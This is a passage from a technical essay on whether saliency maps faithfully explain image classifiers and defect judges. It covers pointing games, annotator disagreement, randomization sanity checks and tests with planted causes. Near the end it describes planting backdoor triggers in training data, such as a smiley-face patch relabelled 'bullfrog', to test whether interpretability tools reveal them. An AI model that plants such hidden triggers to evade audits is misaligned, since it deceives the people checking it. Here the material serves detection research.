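Hits are ambiguous too, because unfaithful maps don't land at random. If they did, hits would be better evidence than misses, since a scratch takes up very little of a photograph and a map that had nothing to do with the model would seldom land on it by luck.

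A method can get a high pointing score without using the model at all, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. The 2016 experiments included a control that always pointed at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, beating layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 68.1% on one of the networks. On COCO, which has more cluttered scenes and tighter outlines, the same control scored only 27.7%. A pointing score of 70% would therefore barely beat the control on PASCAL VOC but far exceed it on COCO. Product photographs are probably closer to those in PASCAL VOC, since a seller who photographs a mug usually centres it.

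Other control maps score better because of how objects look, and a plain map of an image's edges has had the highest score in a pointing game. Some maps computed from a real model may succeed for similar reasons. On the brain scans, LayerCAM had the highest pointing score of the older methods, 30.7%, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that its maps hardly changed when they scrambled the part of the network that makes the final classification. They concluded that its score was weak evidence that its explanations were good.

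The score also depends on the map's resolution. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of a scan on average, which is less than one cell of the 8 by 8 grid in the network's deepest layer. Grad-CAM's peak landed inside them 1.3% of the time. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a finer layer to their own map, its pointing accuracy on these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) similarly found that for several methods, a weighted average of maps from all of a network's layers located objects better than the map from the best single layer. These comparisons changed how the map was drawn but kept the classifier and its verdicts the same.

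The finer map would be a reasonable choice for finding tumours, but a higher score doesn't show that it explains the classifier more faithfully. Researchers still often use this kind of score to choose layers and settings, as the 2016 paper and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues both did on images set aside for the purpose.

### People disagree about where the fault is

So far, the annotation has served as a fixed target. That is roughly true of dogs, but much less so of faults.

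In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement for generated images. In their dataset, SDG-30K, 112 annotators drew boxes around two kinds of defect in about 30,000 images. Artifacts are visual flaws such as fused fingers, and misalignments are conflicts with the prompt, such as three cats instead of the two requested. Sixteen people who weren't involved in the original work then annotated the 1,151 test images from scratch.

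To compare the two sets, Zhang and colleagues paired up boxes of the same type and counted a match if their intersection over union was at least 0.5. They summarized the result as

F1 = 2 × matched pairs / (boxes in the first set + boxes in the second set)

The score was 0.278 for artifacts and 0.409 for misalignments. If each group had drawn 100 boxes around artifacts, only about 28 of each group's boxes would have matched a box from the other group.

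Part of this is due to the strict threshold. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, offset by two pixels sideways and two down, share 64 of the 136 pixels they cover together. That is an overlap of 0.47, too low to count as a match. For boxes 100 pixels across, the same offset would leave an overlap of 0.92. This may be one reason misalignments did better, since their boxes were almost ten times as large on average. But when Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, which two boxes can pass with little overlap, the scores rose only to 0.462 and 0.563. In many cases the second group had evidently boxed something else or nothing.

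Some of the disagreement comes from the task. Annotators were supposed to split a large defective area into separate boxes if it contained independent problems, but could merge small flaws with one cause. They therefore had to judge whether a mangled hand was one defect or four. It also isn't clear where to draw the box for a hat that is in the prompt but missing from the image, as with the missing nuts in the bag of screws.

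The two groups agreed much better on whether an image had a defect at all, with an F1 of 0.792 for artifacts and 0.712 for misalignments. People who give the same verdict on an image often mark different places in it.

Zhang and colleagues call the second group's score a human upper bound for localization, but it is better understood as what one set of competent people scores against another. One version of their own trained detector scored slightly higher on artifacts, at 0.288. This doesn't show that the detector finds artifacts better than people do, because it was trained on tens of thousands of boxes drawn under the original annotation process and could have picked up conventions that the sixteen newcomers didn't share, such as how tightly to draw a box.

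If a judge of generated images scores 0.3 against these boxes, the cause might be poor localization or ordinary human variation, and we can't interpret the score without the figure for human agreement. The disagreement between annotators also weakens both readings of a miss, because they assumed that the annotated place was the right one. A map that misses the box may still be faithful to the model, which may have detected a real defect that the annotator overlooked.

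### Agreement as a way of auditing the model

The strongest case for comparing maps with annotations is that we can use the score to evaluate the model rather than the map, if we already have good reason to trust the map. Angie Boggust and colleagues use the term explanation alignment for the agreement between a model's maps and human annotations, added up over many decisions and reported as a property of the model. A classifier with high accuracy and low alignment may be getting the right answers for reasons that people would reject.

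Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a possible example. Their classifier recognized two types of tumour equally well, with an F1 of 0.97 for each, but their map peaked inside 75.1% of the meningiomas and only 23.6% of the gliomas. Tumour size can't explain much of this gap, because the two types covered similar areas. Meningiomas have sharp margins, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the region that doctors outline. The classifier may have been using the swelling, in which case the low score reflected what it actually used. The researchers offer this only as one interpretation, and they didn't test it by altering the swelling.

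Selvaraju and colleagues followed up a similar suspicion about a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search. It did well on other photographs from the same search but got only 82% right on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps suggested that it was using faces and hairstyles, and it had been classifying female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses to the training set, while keeping the number of photographs per class the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

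Here, the map differed from what people expected, which prompted an investigation. The evidence for the bias came from the pattern of mistakes, the counts and the effect of changing the training data. If the maps had been wrong, these checks would have taken some work but revealed the false alarm.

Using a high score as reassurance is riskier, because people usually stop investigating after a good result. If a shop audits model B with the map that picks out sharp lines, B will look perfectly aligned and nobody will look for the sticker. Explanation alignment therefore depends on the *VisFIS* condition that the maps be faithful. Relying on a high score requires much better evidence about the map than relying on a low one, which is useful even if the map is only moderately trustworthy.

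### VIGOR

In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) apply this kind of audit to multimodal language models, which take in pictures and write text. They ask whether such models "look at what they say". Their benchmark has 1,000 images with masks for 3,011 concepts, including colours, textures, objects, actions and spatial relations. Each mask marks the part of an image that supports a concept.

GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each image from the list of annotated concepts, and every model receives the same caption. For a word such as "belt", the researchers average the attention from that word to each image patch over all the model's layers and attention heads. They count a hit if the most-attended point lies inside the mask for the belt. The models had between 1 and 38 billion parameters. The best one scored 38.7%, compared with 5.7% for random maps.

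Chen and colleagues conclude that current models have "limited visual rationale correctness", and they define a rationale as the image evidence that a model used during prediction. This is a claim about what the models depended on, and attention maps can't support it. Under limitations, they write that a model "may attend to a region without using it for prediction", and that their results concern attention and not definitive causes. The abstract and the headline results omit that restriction.

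Their appendix shows how much the score depends on the choice of map. They repeated the test with Grad-CAM and with LogitLens, which identifies the words that the model's internal representation of each patch would favour. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pointing accuracy was 35.6% with attention, 9.2% with Grad-CAM and 19.6% with LogitLens. The model, images and masks were the same each time, so if the score measured how often the model used the right evidence, at least two of these figures would have to be wrong.

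Chen and colleagues chose attention as their main measure because it agreed best with the masks. This selects the most plausible of the three maps, but they did not check which is most faithful. The choice could be defended as giving the models the benefit of the doubt, but they then attribute any remaining disagreement with the masks to the models.

The attention from "belt" to the image also comes too late to show why a model chose that word. A language model picks each word using the computation at the position before it, so the attention from "belt" is computed once the word is already in the text, and it contributes to what follows. This would be a problem even if attention perfectly recorded the evidence a model uses. In the main test, the models didn't choose the word at all, because GPT-5.4 wrote the captions.

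When eight of the models wrote their own captions, their average pointing accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.8%. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because a model that writes its own caption is scored only on the concepts it mentions, which are probably the easier ones. The ranking of the models stayed much the same.

The masks also have weaknesses. People made or checked many of them for earlier datasets, but software generated about 13,000 of the 31,000, and three models voted on which of those to keep. Human reviewers approved 83% of a sample. For colours and edges, the masks that survived the vote came more often from the attention maps of other multimodal models, so the benchmark partly scores attention maps by how closely they resemble other models' attention maps.

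Still, VIGOR's scores may be informative. Across 16 models, those that agreed better with the masks also tended to do better on tests of hallucination, which is describing things that aren't in the picture (the correlation was 0.70). Looking in the right place may prevent mistakes, or generally better models may just do well on both.

Another result is relevant to judges that output a box with their verdict. Chen and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained further to locate things or to reason about locations in their answers. This training raised the models' attention-based pointing accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Evidently, a model's stated locations can improve while its attention barely changes. The benchmark doesn't show whether the stated locations or the attention, if either, is closer to what the answer depended on. Removing the pixels marked by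 the masks and asking the model again could help to find out.

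## Randomizing the model to see whether the map changes

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a widely used test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A network's weights store everything it has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. The LayerCAM maps that hardly changed when researchers scrambled part of a brain-scan classifier failed this test. The test needs no outlined photographs and no prior decision about what the map should show.

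### Scrambling weights and shuffling labels

In the weight test, researchers compute the map for a photograph, give random weights to the layer nearest the output, and compute the map again. They continue downwards, layer by layer, until no learned weights are left. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, and on smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits or clothing. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact, and got similar results.

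In their other test, they shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7, and train a new network on the mislabelled images. The network can reach 95% accuracy on these images only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If its maps look like those of a normally trained network, the maps can't be showing how images relate to their correct labels, since only the normally trained network learned that.

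The main measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the maps window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern. When the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

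Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its crisp, attractive pictures showed no change however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from one made with completely random weights.

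Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's value. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The same pixels still stood out, but whether they counted for or against "bird" had become random, which a reader who sees only brightness would miss.

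Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed.

### Why some maps resemble edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, so scrambling a network can't affect it. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Edges also lie where people expect an explanation to point, so someone could show a buyer the edges of a scratch as the reason for a rejection without running a judge at all.

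A tiny network shows how a saliency method can end up doing the same thing. It slides one 3 by 3 filter w over an image, replaces negative responses with zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of this total at pixel (i, j) is

∂(total)/∂x_{i,j} = Σ a_{i+k, j+l} · w_{k,l}, summed over k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter responds and 0 elsewhere. In a plain area, the filter responds everywhere or nowhere, so all the pixels get the same value. Along an edge, it responds at some positions but not others, and the values there stand out. This is true even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

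Methods that multiply the gradient by the image have a simpler problem, because the multiplication copies the image into the map. When the researchers multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result, especially when the background was black and so had a value of zero.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

If a method produces the same map whatever the model's weights are, the map can't explain what the model learned. It may happen to mark the right place for model A, but it would mark the same place for model B.

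A map that changes when the model is randomized may still be wrong. Suppose we flip a faithful map of model A from left to right, so that it marks the wrong side of the mug. If we also flip the map of the scrambled model, the rank correlation between the two maps does not change, so the flipped map passes whenever the faithful one does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient.

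A possible real example comes from Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, who scrambled ten randomly chosen layers in each of several networks. They measured change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For two vision transformers, Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.69 and 0.57, which looks like a pass. Then the researchers kept the weights and shuffled the pixels of the photograph instead. The distance between the maps before and after shuffling was 0.000 for both transformers. So these maps depended on the weights but apparently hardly at all on what was in the picture. (The distance also shrinks if a map's values are small, so the figure may exaggerate.)

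The test also compares a trained model with one that no longer works. A method can pass this test and still be unable to distinguish two working models, so it may not help a shop that wants to know whether it has model A or model B.

### The result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that even a sound method can produce the same map after the model is randomized, because of what is in the picture. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing there. A correct map of a trained network highlights it, and so may a correct map of a random network that responds to any pen stroke.

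They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images researchers use for the test. To separate the two, they propose averaging over different tasks that could involve the same image:

effect(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the map of image x for model M, M_t is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test in effect included only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

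Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks on which a trained network should rely on different parts of the picture from a random one. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In the third, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of categories. Guided backpropagation passed the randomization test on all three tasks. On the last, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, whereas the random network's highlighted both photographs.

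Guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least sometimes. The evidence is a set of examples judged by eye, but a few clear examples are enough to refute a general claim of independence. They don't help the doctor with the bone X-ray, because the X-ray's map would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing. Chaszczewicz treats a failure as specific to a particular combination of method, network and task, and I think this is right. A developer should therefore run the test on the judge and the kind of photograph that the shop will use. A scratched mug on a plain background would be a poor choice, because even a random network may respond most strongly at the scratch. A mug that also has a sticker would be better, because a faithful map of model A would then have to leave something out.

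Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the redesigned tests, so Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Why a faithful map might barely change

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the scrambling test and a blurring test. For the blurring test, they replaced the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the model's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, but worse than both under scrambling. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique on which concept relevance propagation builds, also did better than those two methods on the blurring test. They acknowledge that the blurring test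 has weaknesses too, so the conflict doesn't show which ranking is wrong. But they also found problems with the scrambling test itself.

One is that it rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the original map A and the new map B within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to its minimum in absolute value. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, so part of their good result may be due to noise.

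The other problem is that scrambling from the top down leaves much of the model intact at first. We can write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the still-trained lower layers and g is the scrambled layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to the lake in a photograph, g can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider two equal-sized groups of signals feeding into a unit with random weights. If every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other, their theorem implies a chance of at most about 3% that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one.

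Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it unchanged. Scrambling a layer near the top of one such network, ResNet-34, barely changed the map, but the scores for 1,000 classes also stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Since the model had changed little, a faithful map should have looked much the same.

They conclude that the test can show whether scrambling affects a map at all, but that nobody should use the amount of change to rank methods that pass. I find this convincing, but it doesn't explain away guided backpropagation's result on the bone X-rays, because every weight in that network was random, so no trained layers remained to keep the map the same.

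*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a method called SplitLRP. It reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between SplitLRP's maps from before and after scrambling only the last three layers of a network. The paper cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. Binder and colleagues' argument predicts some similarity here, since the lower layers were intact. But this result is harder to excuse, because the last three layers are where this network turns features into a choice of class, and a ranking of pixels that hardly responds to them can reveal little about how the network made that choice.

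### Revised tests and vision transformers

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over noisy copies of the input to reduce the influence of noise in the maps. Efficient MPRT scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity score. A map of random dots should show no increase, because it is already as complex as a map can be.

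Researchers can also vary the order in which they scramble the layers. Binder and colleagues thought that starting with the lowest layers might work better, because this removes the strong learned features first. The order made little difference for at least one method. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the maps lost their structure after the first layer was scrambled, whether that was the top or the bottom one.

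The choice of similarity measure can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with a built-in map. After complete scrambling, its old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to brightness, so by this measure the map seems to have failed the test. But the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, if a map has two patches with values 0.9 and 1.1, swapping them reverses the ranking but gives a cosine of 0.98.

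Some methods pass on every measure reported. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for pixels that suffice to preserve a model's output, and its maps look so much like drawings of edges that the researchers tested whether they were anything more. On 100 photographs, completely scrambling the model produced maps whose correlation with the originals was 0.278, and the intersection over union of the marked regions was 0.042, so the original maps weren't merely edges.

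Others draw a stronger conclusion when a map passes this test. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches. When they scrambled its classification layer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell below 0.5, then levelled off as they continued scrambling. They took this to suggest that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because the flipped map of the mug would also pass. The network's design is better evidence, since the map's values are terms of the class score.

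Maps that pass this test more clearly don't necessarily agree better with annotations either. Cedro and Chlebus compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on a large photograph collection. Scrambling changed the first model's maps by 0.59 to 0.86, depending on the method, and the second's by 0.90 to 0.998. But across their comparisons, pretraining didn't consistently improve how well the maps matched the annotated regions.

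### Scrambling a judge that states a location

All these tests are for read-out locations, where the danger is that the method's output doesn't depend on the model. A stated location always depends on the model, because it is part of the model's output. If a judge of generated images lists the defective cells of a grid, scrambling its weights will turn the list into gibberish, so the stated location will pass the test even if the verdict never depended on it. A judge made of two separate networks, one that scores mugs and one that draws boxes, would pass too.

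The closest experiment is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023). An object detector outputs a box around each object and names the object. The researchers made separate maps for the name and for a box coordinate, such as the position of the left edge. They then randomized three detectors and scored how the maps for the name changed on 15 images, using visual criteria such as texture and resemblance to an edge drawing.

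All four explanation methods scored 7 out of 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On a third detector, Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network lacks the units at which the method discards negative values, so the method reduces to a plain gradient. Padmanabhan and colleagues call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three, but the scores show only that its maps changed more when they scrambled the network.

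A map of the left edge shows which pixels influenced where the detector put the box, but not whether the box, or anything inside it, influenced the verdict.

We could instead scramble only part of a judge. Suppose models A and B each have one output layer for the verdict and another for the box, both fed by the same lower layers. If we scramble the box layer, the boxes become random and the verdicts stay the same. This confirms that neither model's verdict depends on its box, but it doesn't distinguish A from B. A judge that writes its verdict and location as text uses the same weights for both, so it has no separate box layer to scramble.

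Shuffling labels is more useful here as a control. A developer could swap the boxes between training photographs of faulty mugs, keep the verdicts unchanged and retrain the judge. The new judge could learn only where faults usually are. If its boxes still matched the annotated regions well, perhaps because most scratches are on handles, the original judge's good localization score would be weak evidence that it had found the fault in any given photograph.

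## Tests in which the cause of the judgment is known

When a map misses the annotated fault, the map may be wrong about the model, or the model may have used something other than the fault. Scrambling the weights doesn't show which is true. Experimenters can remove the doubt by training a model to depend on a feature they have chosen. Suppose we train a judge on photographs that we label "reject" whenever the mug has a sticker, whether or not it is scratched. We then add and remove stickers and scratches in new photographs to confirm that only the stickers change the verdict. A correct map of this judge highlights the sticker, so a map that highlights a scratch instead is wrong, even though the scratch is there.

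This test also works for a stated location, which always passes a randomization test. If the judge keeps placing its box on scratches, the box doesn't show what the verdict depended on.

Experimenters can also cut part of the picture off from the model's output. They then don't know what the model used, but they know it can't have used that part, so any mark there is a mistake.

### A rule chosen in advance

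*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognizes baseball bats. The network may have learned to predict a bat whenever a picture contains a batter and a glove, although people expect its saliency map to highlight the bat.

They built a simplified version of this problem from 64-by-64-pixel pictures of white shapes on a black background. A picture can contain a letter (A or B), a box 10 pixels wide and a box 4 pixels wide, all in random positions. Any of the three can be absent, so there are 12 kinds of picture. A rule gives each kind its label. Under one rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise, so the letter is irrelevant. Under another, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. A more complicated rule uses the small box to decide the label when the large box is present, and the letter when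 the large box is absent.

Kim and colleagues trained a network on each of seven such rules and tested it on new pictures of every kind. Some kinds differ by only one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects the network's answer depends on. They then measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell on those objects, and counted more than half as a success.

Two of the rules involve a single object. On these, most methods averaged above one half. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did not, even though plain gradients had passed the randomization tests. All the methods did worse when the picture also contained an irrelevant object, because some of the attribution moved to it.

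On the five rules that involve several objects, most averages fell below one half. With one exception, no method succeeded on every kind of picture under any of these rules. Integrated gradients was among the best methods, yet its maps highlighted nearly every object under every rule. The large box sometimes looked like the most important object even when the network ignored it. Someone could not have used these maps to distinguish two networks that followed different rules, which is the difficulty with models A and B.

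Some of the failures may be due to the answer key. Under the more complicated rule, a picture with only the large box gets a 0 because the small box is missing. A missing box has no pixels, so no map could have shown the whole cause, yet the key counts only the large box as correct. Every method did badly on these pictures. But the methods also did badly when both boxes were present, where the key is not in doubt.

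Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of baseball stadiums as the background. The worst scores fell further and were now far below one half even for the single-object rules. Kim and colleagues suggest that scores on the plain pictures are roughly an optimistic upper bound for scores on realistic ones.

### Grids with cut connections

An older test arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and checks whether the map for one class stays within that class's cell. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that the network processes the whole grid. If two cells contain dogs of different breeds, the second dog's fur may raise the score for the first breed, so a map that marks both dogs may be faithful.

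They therefore passed each photograph through the network's convolutional layers separately and gave each cell its own output layer, so the score for the top left cell can't depend on anything in the other three. To detect methods that highlight whatever looks like the class, whether or not the network used it, they put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right cell. Such a method would mark both cells.

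Grad-CAM did mark both. The gradient methods marked almost nothing outside the correct cell, and occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected cell can't change the score. RISE did well on about half the images but gave noisy maps for the rest, because a pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit whenever it shares a random mask with a pixel that matters.

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. On the ordinary grid, positive values in the gradient maps for the input pixels were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Cutting the connections makes the gradient exactly zero in the other cells, so these methods can't mark them, but the map inside the correct cell may be as noisy as before. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't check anything within that cell. If each cell held a photograph of a mug, the test could detect a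 map that marked the wrong mug, but not one that marked the scratch on the correct mug when the sticker was the cause.

They also found that Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid partly because its task was easier. It usually explains only the part of the network from the last convolutional layer onwards. When they applied integrated gradients at that same layer, its attributions stayed within the correct cell about as well as Grad-CAM's.

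A longer version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), adds layer-wise relevance propagation, which also did almost perfectly on the disconnected grid. But this method can give different maps for two networks that compute the same outputs with differently arranged layers, so someone could write an equivalent network in which it assigns relevance to disconnected cells.

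### Maps over areas the network cannot use

Grad-CAM marks both copies because of how it weights its grids. If B_v(i,j) is the strength of pattern v at position (i,j) in the last convolutional layer, the map is

M(i,j) = max(0, Σ_v α_v · B_v(i,j))

where α_v is the gradient of the score with respect to B_v, averaged over all positions. Suppose one pattern appears with strength 1 at the top of a picture and again at the bottom, and the score has a gradient of 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The average is 0.5, so the map has a value of 0.5 in both places. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each position by its own gradient and gets 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom.

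Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested how much this matters in a network that works reasonably well. The last convolutional layer of their network has 14 rows of cells. Before training, they set all the weights leading out of the bottom nine rows to zero and kept them there. The cells in the top five rows still draw on pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the network's output. The network still named the right class, out of 1,000, for 66.5% of photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

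One hundred of the test images join the top of one animal photograph to the bottom of another of the same class. Another hundred, drawn by an image generator, show one animal on top of another of the same kind. In both sets, the second animal is mostly in the strip that the network couldn't see. A map's error is the square root of the sum of its squared values in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map scores 0, and a uniformly grey one scores about 0.49.

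Grad-CAM scored 0.227 on the joined photographs and 0.216 on the generated images. Of the eight methods compared, only HiResCAM scored 0. EigenCAM scored 0.517 and 0.558, worse than a grey map. Grad-CAM's error is smaller than it looks, because a score of 0.227 means that the strip contains about 5% of the map's squared brightness. But nothing in the strip could have affected the output, and a person who saw the second animal highlighted could not know that.

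HiResCAM made the opposite mistake, leaving out areas that could affect the network's output. Its maps were blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image could not affect the output. The rest of the blank area corresponds to cells whose weights were zero, but it could still affect the output through the cells above them. If a judge rejected a mug because of a scratch in that area, HiResCAM would not highlight the scratch.

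Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a small network with random weights and no connection to the lower half of the image. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the unseen half. The proof covers only untrained networks, but the experiment shows a similar effect after training. They note that Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests. Its maps depend on the weights, but the averaging discards the information about where the network used each pattern.

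### Features that nobody suspects

The experimenters in these tests knew where the right answer was, but a developer who inherits model B doesn't know that stickers matter and wants to learn this from the maps.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees or recognize dog breeds. They planted a false clue in the training images of one class. The clue was a small text tag (such as a hospital's initials), a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network depended on the clue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as defective if more than 85% of these images switched to the clue's class. For a network to count as normal, fewer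 than 10% could switch, whichever clue was added.

They then compared each map of a tagged image with a picture of the tag alone, using the structural similarity index. In the table, the first number in each pair is for a network that depends on the tag and the second is for one that ignores it.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
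| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network ignored it as when the network used it. On dog breeds, plain gradients highlighted it slightly more when the network ignored it. A developer has only one network and sees only one number from each pair, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best in every case, but it also gave the strongest false alarms.

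Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of defective and normal networks on images without the clue, to imitate a developer who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the maps couldn't conclusively reveal the defect. The measure is hard to interpret, because low similarity could simply mean that two separately trained networks have different maps. Also, even a faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, just as model B's map can't highlight a sticker on a mug without one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same situation and concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective.

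Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who weren't warned about a possible false clue, the median rating of the defective network was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating any further. The only group that rejected the network, with a median of 2, had received the warning and an explanation that measures the influence of concepts chosen in advance. That method can test for a sticker only if stickers are among the chosen concepts.

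Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers that make a network give a particular wrong answer. Each patch they used was 64 pixels square and covered about 8% of the image. For example, they pasted a smiley face into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label to "bullfrog". The network then answered "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when the smiley face appeared anywhere in a photograph.

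One study tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, in which every photograph already contained the trigger. For 100 photographs and two networks, it measured the correlation between each method's map and the area the patch covered. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but modestly.

This scoring is somewhat harsh, because a network might recognize the smiley face by its eyes, and a faithful map would then leave most of the patch dark. But the comparison with the edge detector is still discouraging for a developer, who could have used it to find many of the same places without running the network.

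Casper and colleagues think developers should also use tools that construct an image from scratch to provoke a given answer, since these don't require a photograph containing the trigger. They showed people the resulting images and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Even with the best individual tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

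### Causes that are not patches

Most of the planted causes in these experiments are compact objects with clear boundaries, and the networks depend on them heavily. Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be much easier to find than the flaws developers face in practice. They also question how much failing their benchmark should count against a tool.

The methods did worse on a few planted causes that were more spread out across the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps did poorly at revealing a network's dependence on background blur, even when the experimenters knew to look for it. Casper and colleagues included some triggers that changed the style of the whole image, for example to jellybeans or wood grain. They left these triggers out of the attribution test, and none of the tools that construct images helped people recognize them. A detector of fake photographs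 that had learned to recognize a file format would pose a similar problem, because compression leaves traces throughout the picture.

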